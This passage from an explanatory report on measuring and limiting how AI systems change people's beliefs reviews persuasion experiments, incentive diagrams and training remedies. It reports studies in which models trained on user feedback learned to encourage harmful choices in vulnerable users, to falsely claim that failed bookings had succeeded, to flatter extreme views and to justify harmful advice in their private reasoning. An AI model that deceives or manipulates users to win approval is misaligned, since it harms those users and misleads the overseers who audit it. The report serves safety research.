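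*DeliberationBench* uses results from four American polls, chosen to be recent and on topics that had not changed much since. It leaves out issues such as immigration because they had changed too much. Its supplement lists all 65 proposals, more than half of which concern chatbots.

| Subject of the poll | Year | US participants | Proposals used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and benefits | 2019 | 523 | 9 | A wealth tax on the richest taxpayers |
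| Climate and energy | 2021 | 962 | 12 | New nuclear power plants |
| Voting | 2022 | 582 | 8 | A national holiday on election day |
| AI chatbots | 2023 | 393 | 36 | Letting users have romantic relationships with chatbots |

#### The experiment

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 people in the United States through the online research platform Prolific. They randomly assigned each person to one of 12 topics and one of six AI models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. Each person rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to the model, and rated the proposals again.

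The researchers asked three-quarters of the participants to use the model as a discussion partner on their topic. They told these models only to keep their names and makers secret, because they wanted to measure ordinary behaviour, not deliberate persuasion. The remaining quarter, the control group, talked about travel. This control was especially important for the proposals about chatbots, since using a chatbot might itself change people's views of how chatbots should behave. On average, the policy conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

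About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved an average of 0.94 points on the proposals about American politics and 1.30 points on those about chatbots. Some of this movement is noise, because people rarely give identical ratings twice.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong by chance if none existed. In the control group, they found no evidence of one (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). The influence therefore seems to come from discussing the topic, not from using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

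Disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of people's ratings, fell by 0.13 in the original polls but rose after the AI conversations, by 0.11 for the political proposals and 0.10 for the chatbot proposals. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not confirm this.

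The researchers found no overall differences between the six models in their effect on views, although participants liked some models much more than others. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed small differences.

#### Limits of the standard

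The judges in this test are the participants in earlier polls and the experts who chose their briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of materials can be completely free of bias. The approach also draws on Western liberal ideas of democracy, and all the data come from the United States. Old polls become less useful as facts and attitudes change, which may happen quickly for chatbots.

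Because different people took part in the polls and the experiment, the test can compare only groups and cannot show whether a particular person would endorse their new opinion after deliberation. Averages can also hide opposite changes in different people, as with the anxious and calm patients. The researchers partly checked for this by looking at subgroups, and the association held among people with the same party or similar initial views.

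The comparison also depends more on the direction and pattern of changes than on their size. If a model moved people five times as far as the polls did on every proposal, its effects would still correlate perfectly with those of the polls. An influence budget would detect this difference, so the two could be used together.

Hewitt and colleagues call their standard procedural because it rests on a fair process rather than a view about which policies are right. But the experiment compares only outcomes, so a model that used guilt or false statistics to push people towards the poll results would score well. A developer could look up those results and train a model to produce them, and the researchers warn against using the benchmark as a training target.

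A model may also do better than the polls, for example by giving people an important fact that the briefing materials left out. Marking it down for the difference would be a mistake, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large disagreement separately. They would be especially concerned about any disagreement that favoured the model's developer.

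## Removing the AI system's incentive to change people

A developer can train an AI system so that changing people does not increase its reward, instead of limiting how much people change. The developer then doesn't have to choose a value for ε or decide which beliefs are good. However, the developer does have to know how the system's actions lead to its reward, and which of those causal paths go through its users.

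### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows these routes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender that earns a reward for clicks. The diagram has a node for the system's decision (which posts to show), a node for its reward (clicks) and nodes for other things that matter, such as the user's opinions. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Posts affect clicks along two paths:

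posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The direct path exists because people click on posts that interest them, and the longer path because posts can change people's opinions, which affect what they click on.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if its reward depends on how it influences them. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the system's decision through the opinions to the reward.

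Suppose a news service shows each reader one story on Monday and a political story on Tuesday, and its recommender earns one point per click. On Tuesday, 80% of angry readers click and 30% of calm ones do. (The figures are invented.)

| Monday's story | Readers who click on Monday | Readers left angry | Average clicks over both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge repairs | 50% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Political scandal | 40% | 60% | 1.00 |

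A recommender trained to maximise clicks over both days shows the scandal, even though fewer people click on it. If the scandal left only 10% of readers angry, it would get 0.75 clicks instead of 1. The difference comes from the additional anger, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on anger.

The diagram alone does not show how strong an incentive is or whether the system intends to act on it. As *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains, intention concerns why a system chose its behaviour, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether the best possible behaviour would gain or lose from controlling something. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training produces systems that act on the incentive.

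### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already behaved safely in almost all of their test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers retrained the model to copy its best-rated conversations and avoid its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

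| Conversation | What tended to earn good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
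| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these tests every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reran the therapy test with a mix of users. Background notes described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

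Pooled figures would hide this targeting, as they did with the anxious and calm patients. If a system raised the chance of a harmful choice from 50% to 99% for 2% of its users, the divergence for the pooled choices would be only about 0.0002 nats.

#### Attempts to fix the behaviour

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that left the reward unchanged. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

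They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking test, filtering stopped it from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from travelling instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

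The researchers also let the model reason privately before replying, and read what it wrote. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so an auditor who searched this reasoning for admissions of bad intent would rarely find one.

No real people took part, and the researchers call the advice test unrealistic because harmful actions in it lead to good experiences. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this.

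#### Later evidence

The same incentive can produce different behaviour. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of the therapy, advice and politics tests. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers measured how much worse each model treated these users than the others.

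Larger models targeted vulnerable users less in the therapy test but more in the advice and politics tests. The rank correlations between model size and the gap in how models treated vulnerable and other users were −0.84, 0.81 and 0.72, respectively. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details such as whether the model played a therapist and whether it had to infer a user's vulnerability from their writing. In the therapy test, the larger models could earn high ratings in less harmful ways. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

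The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply that pleased a user could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write. A model that rarely writes harmful replies then has few chances to be rewarded for them. This protection depends on how the model behaves before training, and with only 11 small models tested, it is hard to know how widely it applies.

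The effects found with real users are milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a language model partly to earn "Love Reactions", a form of positive user feedback. Messages such as "bye, sending love!" had often received these reactions, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained most heavily on this signal. The model had learned to exploit the signal in a harmless way.

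*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users sometimes gave good ratings to conversations that could weaken their control over their own lives, for example when an assistant made a value judgement for them. The researchers then tested preference models, which predict the replies people will prefer and are used by developers to train assistants. They generated several replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The users' ratings suggested that this would strongly favour disempowering replies, but it did not. The researchers also warn that ordinary preference-model training may not reliably reduce such replies.

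### Scoring actions as if the person had not changed

A more direct remedy is to prevent changes in the person's state from affecting the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Changing those opinions would then not increase the reward, but showing interesting posts still would. To keep the predictions based on the original opinions, the developer could train the model on the clicks each post receives when shown by itself, so that earlier posts haven't influenced the user.

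Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this idea. They call part of the world a "delicate state" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs may qualify, since it could be unethical to have a system rank beliefs and steer people towards the best ones. In simplified notation, their path-specific objective gives each possible action a the score

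average of U(a, Z(ā))

where U is the total reward, ā is a default action and Z(ā) is the delicate state as it would have developed after ā. The calculation assumes that the system's later actions follow its current plans.

In the news service example, the delicate state is the reader's anger, and the default action is showing the story about bridge repairs.

1. Forecast the readers' anger after the default story, which is 10%.
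2. Work out the clicks each story would bring if 10% of readers were angry on Tuesday. The bridge story earns 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.85, and the scandal earns 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.75.
3. Show the story with the higher score, which is now the bridge story.

The forecast of people's views may come from simulating a trusted recommender, from a rule about how views usually develop, or from assuming that they don't change. It must not depend on the action the system is considering, because the system would then have an incentive to change people again.

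#### Pushing a person into a river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a software agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 point for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path and earns 1.

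The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. If it pushed the person into the river by accident, it took the short path afterwards, and its average score rose to 1.43. The researchers consider this flexibility useful in many cases. A news recommender trained this way would not make readers angry to get more clicks, but it could still get more clicks from anger that had some other cause.

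#### Estimating the score

When the system acts over more than one step, experiments alone cannot measure this kind of path-specific effect, because one event can lie on both a permitted path and a forbidden one. If Monday's story brings a reader back on Tuesday, the visit produces clicks, which should count, but it may also change the reader's beliefs, and the effect of that change on later clicks should not count. The developer needs a simulator or additional assumptions to separate the two effects. The developer also has to observe beliefs well enough to forecast them, and decide which parts of a person's life are delicate.

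### Training with a short horizon

A system's horizon is how far ahead its training counts rewards. If the news recommender earned a reward only for Monday's clicks, it would show the story about the bridge, because the gain from angry readers comes on Tuesday. A short horizon removes some incentives to change people without requiring a model of the reader.

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Leaving him alone earns 10 points per step. Showing him conspiracy content loses 100 points at first because he dislikes it, but earns 100 at every later step because he has come to like it. Leaving Bob alone earns more over two steps (20 points versus 0), but influencing him earns more over three (100 versus 30). The researchers prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change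 is permanent, influence always becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if it raises the average long-run reward.

A shorter horizon can also create an incentive to promote clickbait, which brings in clicks today but loses a platform its users' trust later. Only a system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

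Shortening the horizon does not discourage influence that increases reward within a single step. In a chat, one step may be a reply or a whole conversation. If the user rates a reply after reading it, the reply can flatter or mislead them before they choose a rating. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the therapy and politics conversations lasted one step and the others two, which was long enough for the model to learn to lie and manipulate. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether longer horizons made the problem worse.

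A system that looks only one step ahead may also be less useful. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the system on the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The system maximises this sum one step at a time. For example, a doctor could approve a reply that explains back exercises, even though the benefit takes weeks to appear. The assistant would have no reason to begin a long scheme that the doctor did not understand, because the early steps would earn no approval.

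*MONA* replaces exploitation over many steps with exploitation within a single step, a problem the paper describes as easier to fix. However, if the overseer were the patient instead of the doctor, the assistant could still gain by saying whatever won the patient's approval.

### Whose preferences should count

A reward based on what people want has to use their preferences from some point in time. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options, including the natural shifts discussed earlier. The table shows four others.

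| Preferences used to score the system | Where something similar occurs | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Recommenders trained for long-term engagement | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Chat assistants trained on ratings of finished replies | Earlier objections to the influence do not count |
| Those the person had at the start | A model of preferences learned once and then fixed | The system may hold people back from changing |
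| One set chosen as correct | Attempts to correct for people's biases | Somebody has to choose it |

The third row includes the proposal to reward clicks predicted from a user's original opinions. This proposal removes the instrumental control incentive, but Carroll and colleagues use a broader test, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal way of pursuing it changes how people's preferences develop. A system that serves people's initial preferences can fail this test by keeping those preferences from changing, as in the earlier case of the conspiracy theorist. Updating the system's model of their preferences might not help, because by then people might just repeat their initial preferences.

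All eight options either allow undesirable influence or are so cautious that they often rule out everything except doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues also explain why a better formula may not solve this. In another example, Diana is tired and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she starts, she is glad of the nudges. The researchers give this case the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist but might approve of nudging Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so telling them apart requires a moral judgement about what kind of change is acceptable.

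*RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people for feedback after they have seen a simulation of what happens next. Before rating the assistant, a traveller who had been told that a booking succeeded would find out that there was no ticket. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that such hindsight generally reduces the gap between what training rewards and what serves people. Many lies would then go unrewarded. But hindsight still relies on the preferences people have at the end, so Bob, once converted, would look back and rate the system highly.

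### Influence without an incentive

Removing an AI system's incentive to change people does not limit how much it influences them. Farquhar and colleagues found this when they tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, meaning that the recommender should have no incentive to change them, but let it compete for users' loyalty.

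With the path-specific objective, preferences drifted more slowly than with ordinary training. The recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the recommender chose articles at random. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, and in this simulation that alone narrowed their tastes.

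The researchers conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove stability in general.

Protecting users' preferences also leaves a system other ways to gain from influencing people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes changing what users want from changing who the users are. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, which can look like an improvement in its recommendations. A recommender that is allowed to build loyalty could gain in this way without changing anyone's opinions.

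Side effects can be large, as the news service example shows. Suppose that 60% of readers click on the scandal on Monday, instead of 40%. The scandal's path-specific score rises to 0.95, above the bridge story's 0.85, so the recommender shows the scandal and leaves 60% of readers angry instead of 10%. Their anger adds nothing to the score, but the divergence from the baseline is 0.75 nats, 7.5 times a budget of 0.1. A chat assistant that imitates manipulative text could do similar harm.

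Kanwal and Tran propose a cumulative limit B, which would count the readers' shift whatever its cause. But to enforce it, the news service would have to measure how its stories change people.

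## Measuring influence in experiments with people

Researchers have measured how AI systems change people's beliefs and choices in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. Usually, an AI system argues for a position in a typed conversation of about ten minutes.

### How a belief shift is estimated

Suppose the hospital asks patients how confident they are, from 0 to 100, that surgery would help them. It randomly assigns half of them to discuss their treatment with the assistant and the other half to discuss gardening with it, then asks again. Suppose average confidence rises from 50 to 62 in the first group and from 50 to 54 in the second. The second group's rise may come from chance or from having thought about the question twice. The estimated effect of discussing treatment is therefore 62 − 54 = 8 points, rather than the first group's full rise of 12.

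Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so other causes of change should affect both equally. The first rating lets researchers correct for chance differences between the groups and see who disagreed with the AI system at the start, though it is not strictly necessary.

The control group's activity sets the baseline. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control group watched a video unrelated to politics instead of talking to a chatbot. Other studies, such as *DeliberationBench*, give the control group a chat on a neutral topic. Researchers can also give the control group written arguments for the same position, so that the experiment measures only what the conversation adds.

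People who leave an experiment partway through can distort the comparison between groups. If patients who disagreed with an assistant got annoyed with it and quit, the remaining patients would make it look more persuasive than it was. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report losing between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assigning them to groups. The main results held when they repeated the analysis assuming that these people had not changed their minds.

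Participants who rate their opinion minutes after a conversation may not hold it for long, and they give up nothing by reporting it. Some researchers therefore contact participants again later, or give them a chance to act on their opinion, for example by donating money.

### How far one conversation moves opinions

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them of it. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with the control group. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

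The researchers varied the models' instructions and training to find out what made them persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In another test, open models generated at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points.

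They also checked 466,769 factual claims made by the models and rated 81% of them accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

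False claims do not seem to have caused the larger effect. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. The errors may be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

#### AI systems against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent AI models with five groups of human persuaders. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, the conversations were about British policy issues.

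| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions, in points | AI's advantage over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

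The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This is some evidence that limiting an assistant's output limits its influence, although the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

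Participants were poor at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that the persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

### Manipulative techniques and their effects

The political experiments measured persuasion of any kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and, separately, how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

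Each participant considered a public policy, or chose between two fictional investment funds or two fictional food supplements. A third of participants turned over cards with arguments slanted towards one option. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For half of these people, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt, and for the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

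Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they had not. These counts are uncertain because the model's labels matched those of experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched those of human judges on only 57% of a harder set.

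The table shows the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially preferred the other option.

| Subject | Slanted cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the model told to manipulate did not change significantly more minds than the one with only a hidden goal. In health it did, but the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model less engaging on health, and participants in that experiment found it repetitive. The health cards, written as reviews by other users, were also unusually persuasive.

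People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged opponents or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when somebody was already resisting.

#### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, also found that detecting manipulation is little help in judging its effect. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who asked it for everyday advice, for instance about feeling lonely or whether to start investing.

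The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. The model had a harmful hidden incentive, a benevolent one or none, and either received a profile of the user or did not. With a harmful incentive, it might encourage a lonely person to depend on the chatbot. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as one about whether AI can provide emotional support, from 0 to 100.

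Shen and colleagues then applied four existing automated methods for judging manipulation or persuasion to the conversations. Almost all the scores barely correlated with how much people's beliefs changed. The strongest correlation was 0.14, for a general rating of persuasiveness. A developer who trains software to recognise manipulative methods, as El-Sayed and colleagues suggest, would therefore still have to measure influence separately.

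#### What people do

Changes in behaviour can be much smaller than changes in opinion. In the finance experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the manipulative model raised the share of people who switched funds by 30 percentage points compared with the cards. It raised the share willing to invest a small bonus in their chosen strategy by only 10 points, from 52% to 62%. In the health experiment, the manipulative model had no significant effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

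A system designed to change behaviour can have a larger effect. In the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to professional canvassers, whose company had raised money for the charity for seven years, raised it by about 7 pence. An auditor therefore can't infer an effect on behaviour from an effect on opinion, and has to measure the behaviour the limit is meant to cover.

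### Converting a result into nats

None of these four studies reports a KL divergence, but the finance experiment gives enough detail to calculate one. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 327 of 502 switched after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 153 of 435 after reading the cards.

1. With the model, the distribution P is 327/502 = 0.651 for switching and 0.349 for not switching.
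2. With the cards, the distribution Q is 153/435 = 0.352 for switching and 0.648 for not switching.
3. The ratios P/Q are 1.852 for switching and 0.538 for not switching.
4. The divergence is 0.651 ln 1.852 + 0.349 ln 0.538 ≈ 0.401 − 0.216 = 0.185 nats.

This exceeds a budget of 0.1 nats. Sampling error is considerable, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.26 nats. The same calculation gives 0.069 nats for public policy and 0.015 for health, so the model would exceed the budget on only one of the three subjects, finance. For the decision to invest the bonus, the divergence is 0.021 nats, so on finance the model would fail a limit on influence over beliefs but pass the same limit on influence over behaviour.

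The figure of 0.185 nats leaves out some of the model's influence. The cards were slanted, so the baseline already includes some persuasion. Recording only whether people switched also discards how far they moved, and by the data-processing inequality this can lower the divergence but not raise it.

An average shift on a 0–100 scale is harder to convert to a divergence because it does not determine the whole distribution of answers. If the answers in both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the divergence is ½ × (shift / standard deviation)². Assuming a standard deviation of 30 points, the 9.4-point average effect from 2025 gives ½ × (9.4/30)² = 0.049 nats. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it gives 0.110 nats, so whether a system met a budget of 0.1 nats could depend entirely on which standard deviation is assumed.

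### Changes that cancel out

Opposite changes can cancel out in an average, as with the anxious and calm patients. In the extreme case, 500 of 1,000 people would choose treatment A without an assistant and the other 500 would choose treatment B, but the assistant persuades them all to switch. The measured divergence is zero, although the assistant has changed every decision.

Researchers can detect this by asking people's preferences first and analysing the two groups separately. Everyone who initially preferred A would have chosen it without the assistant, but none of them chooses it after using the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues divide their participants this way, by whether they initially agreed with the option that the model or the cards promoted.

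But no experiment can observe the same person both with and without the conversation, so opposite changes can also cancel out unnoticed within a group of people who started with the same preference. In the finance experiment, 65% switched with the model and 35% with the cards. The simplest explanation is that the model changed the outcome for 30% of people. The figures would be the same if the 35% who would have switched after reading the cards kept their preference after talking to the model, and the other 65% did the reverse. The model would then have changed the outcome for everybody. This extreme is implausible, but the two percentages don't rule it out.

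PUPPET gives some idea of how much individual change an average might hide. The median belief change was close to zero, yet people's ratings moved by an average of 15.8 points in one direction or the other. Some of this movement is noise, but we can't tell how much because Shen and colleagues had no control group that rated the statements twice without talking to an AI system. An auditor could add such a group and compare the two groups' spread of changes as well as their averages. A larger spread among people who talked to the system would mean that it affected people differently, even if the average effect was zero.

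### Rare outcomes and small budgets

The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows quickly as the outcome becomes rarer. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a change, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Rate under the baseline | Rate with the AI system | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
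| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 23.5 million |

Even the 76,977 participants in the 2025 political study would be too few to detect the third change reliably. They would be enough to detect a rise in an outcome's probability from one in a million to 1.2%, the most a budget of 0.1 nats allows, but a far smaller rise could still be serious.

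Influence on a small vulnerable group is similarly hard to detect. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in 2% of its users. Suppose an assistant raised the rate of some harmful choice from 5% to 50% in such a group and left everyone else at 5%. The overall rate would rise only to 5.9%, and an experiment would need about 10,000 people in each arm to detect the change. Researchers would need far fewer if they knew in advance who was vulnerable and recruited those people.

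Very small budgets are also hard to check. KL divergence is never negative, so chance differences between two groups always push the estimate up. For a yes-or-no choice with 500 people in each group, the estimate would average about 0.002 nats even if the assistant had no influence. A budget of about 0.0002 nats prevents the assistant from shifting an even split by more than one percentage point. An experiment would need 5,000 people per group just to bring the average error down to the size of that budget.

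Researchers cannot ethically test the worst outcomes directly. A hospital, for example, could not ask an assistant to talk patients out of life-saving treatment to see how many would agree. Akbulut and colleagues put only small bonuses at stake and told participants afterwards that the funds and supplements were fictional. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm and warn that their data may understate influence when the stakes are higher.

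### Minutes of conversation and months of use

Much of the effect of one conversation fades. In the 2025 political study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their three experiments on policy opinions, and 2,782 people rated the issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

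A fading effect still matters if people act on it before it fades. A patient who signs a consent form for surgery the same day they talk to an assistant may have the operation even if the assistant's influence is gone months later. An auditor should therefore measure influence when people usually make the decision.

These follow-ups also don't show what happens when people talk to an assistant every day. Suppose one conversation moves an opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the effect remains a month later. If effects add up and fade at a steady rate, one conversation a month would eventually produce a shift of about 17 points. One a day would produce a shift of more than 300 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The effects must therefore level off at some point, but experiments with single conversations cannot show where. People might stop listening after the third conversation,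 or they might come to trust the assistant more.

The experiments may also overstate everyday influence. Researchers paid participants to have a conversation that many people would avoid or abandon, and in most of these studies they told the model to persuade. *DeliberationBench* is an exception, since most of the models it tested had no such instruction.

A better test would randomly give some people access to an assistant for several months and compare their decisions with those of people without it. It would be expensive, and many in the control group would probably use another AI system. The company might also have replaced the tested version of the assistant by the time the results were ready.

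### Simulated users

Language models that simulate users are cheap, can hold thousands of conversations overnight and cannot be harmed. Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy test with simulated participants as well as real ones, and counted how many of Gemini's replies contained manipulative techniques.

| Instructions to the model | Replies to real people | Replies to simulated people |
|---|---|---|
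| Hidden goal and told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation ranked the two sets of instructions correctly but gave rates more than twice as high as those measured with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently from real ones in conversation. They also note that researchers can prompt a model to act more aggressively when no real people are involved. Either way, a rate measured on simulated users would be a poor estimate of how a deployed system behaves.

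Predicting how far real people change their minds is even harder. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the transcript of each PUPPET conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual belief changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores made little consistent difference.

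The best model's root-mean-square error was 20 points on the 100-point scale. Since the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, predicting the average change for everyone would have done almost as well. The models could also read what the real person had written during the conversation, an advantage that a simulated user would not have.

Averages were easier to predict. Depending on the model, the average predicted change was between 1.6 points too low and 2.8 points too high. But errors of this size matter for a strict budget. The direction of the error also differed between models, so a company could choose the model that made its assistant look least influential.

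Simulated users are useful for finding problems before a trial, such as a prompt that makes a model start using guilt to persuade users. They can also stand in for people in tests that would be too dangerous to run with volunteers. They cannot yet show that a system stays within a limit on how much it changes people's beliefs, because researchers would first have to check their predictions against real people on the same topic and in the same country. Akbulut and colleagues found that even results from real people in one country were an unreliable guide to results in another, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

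## Auditing a system against an influence limit

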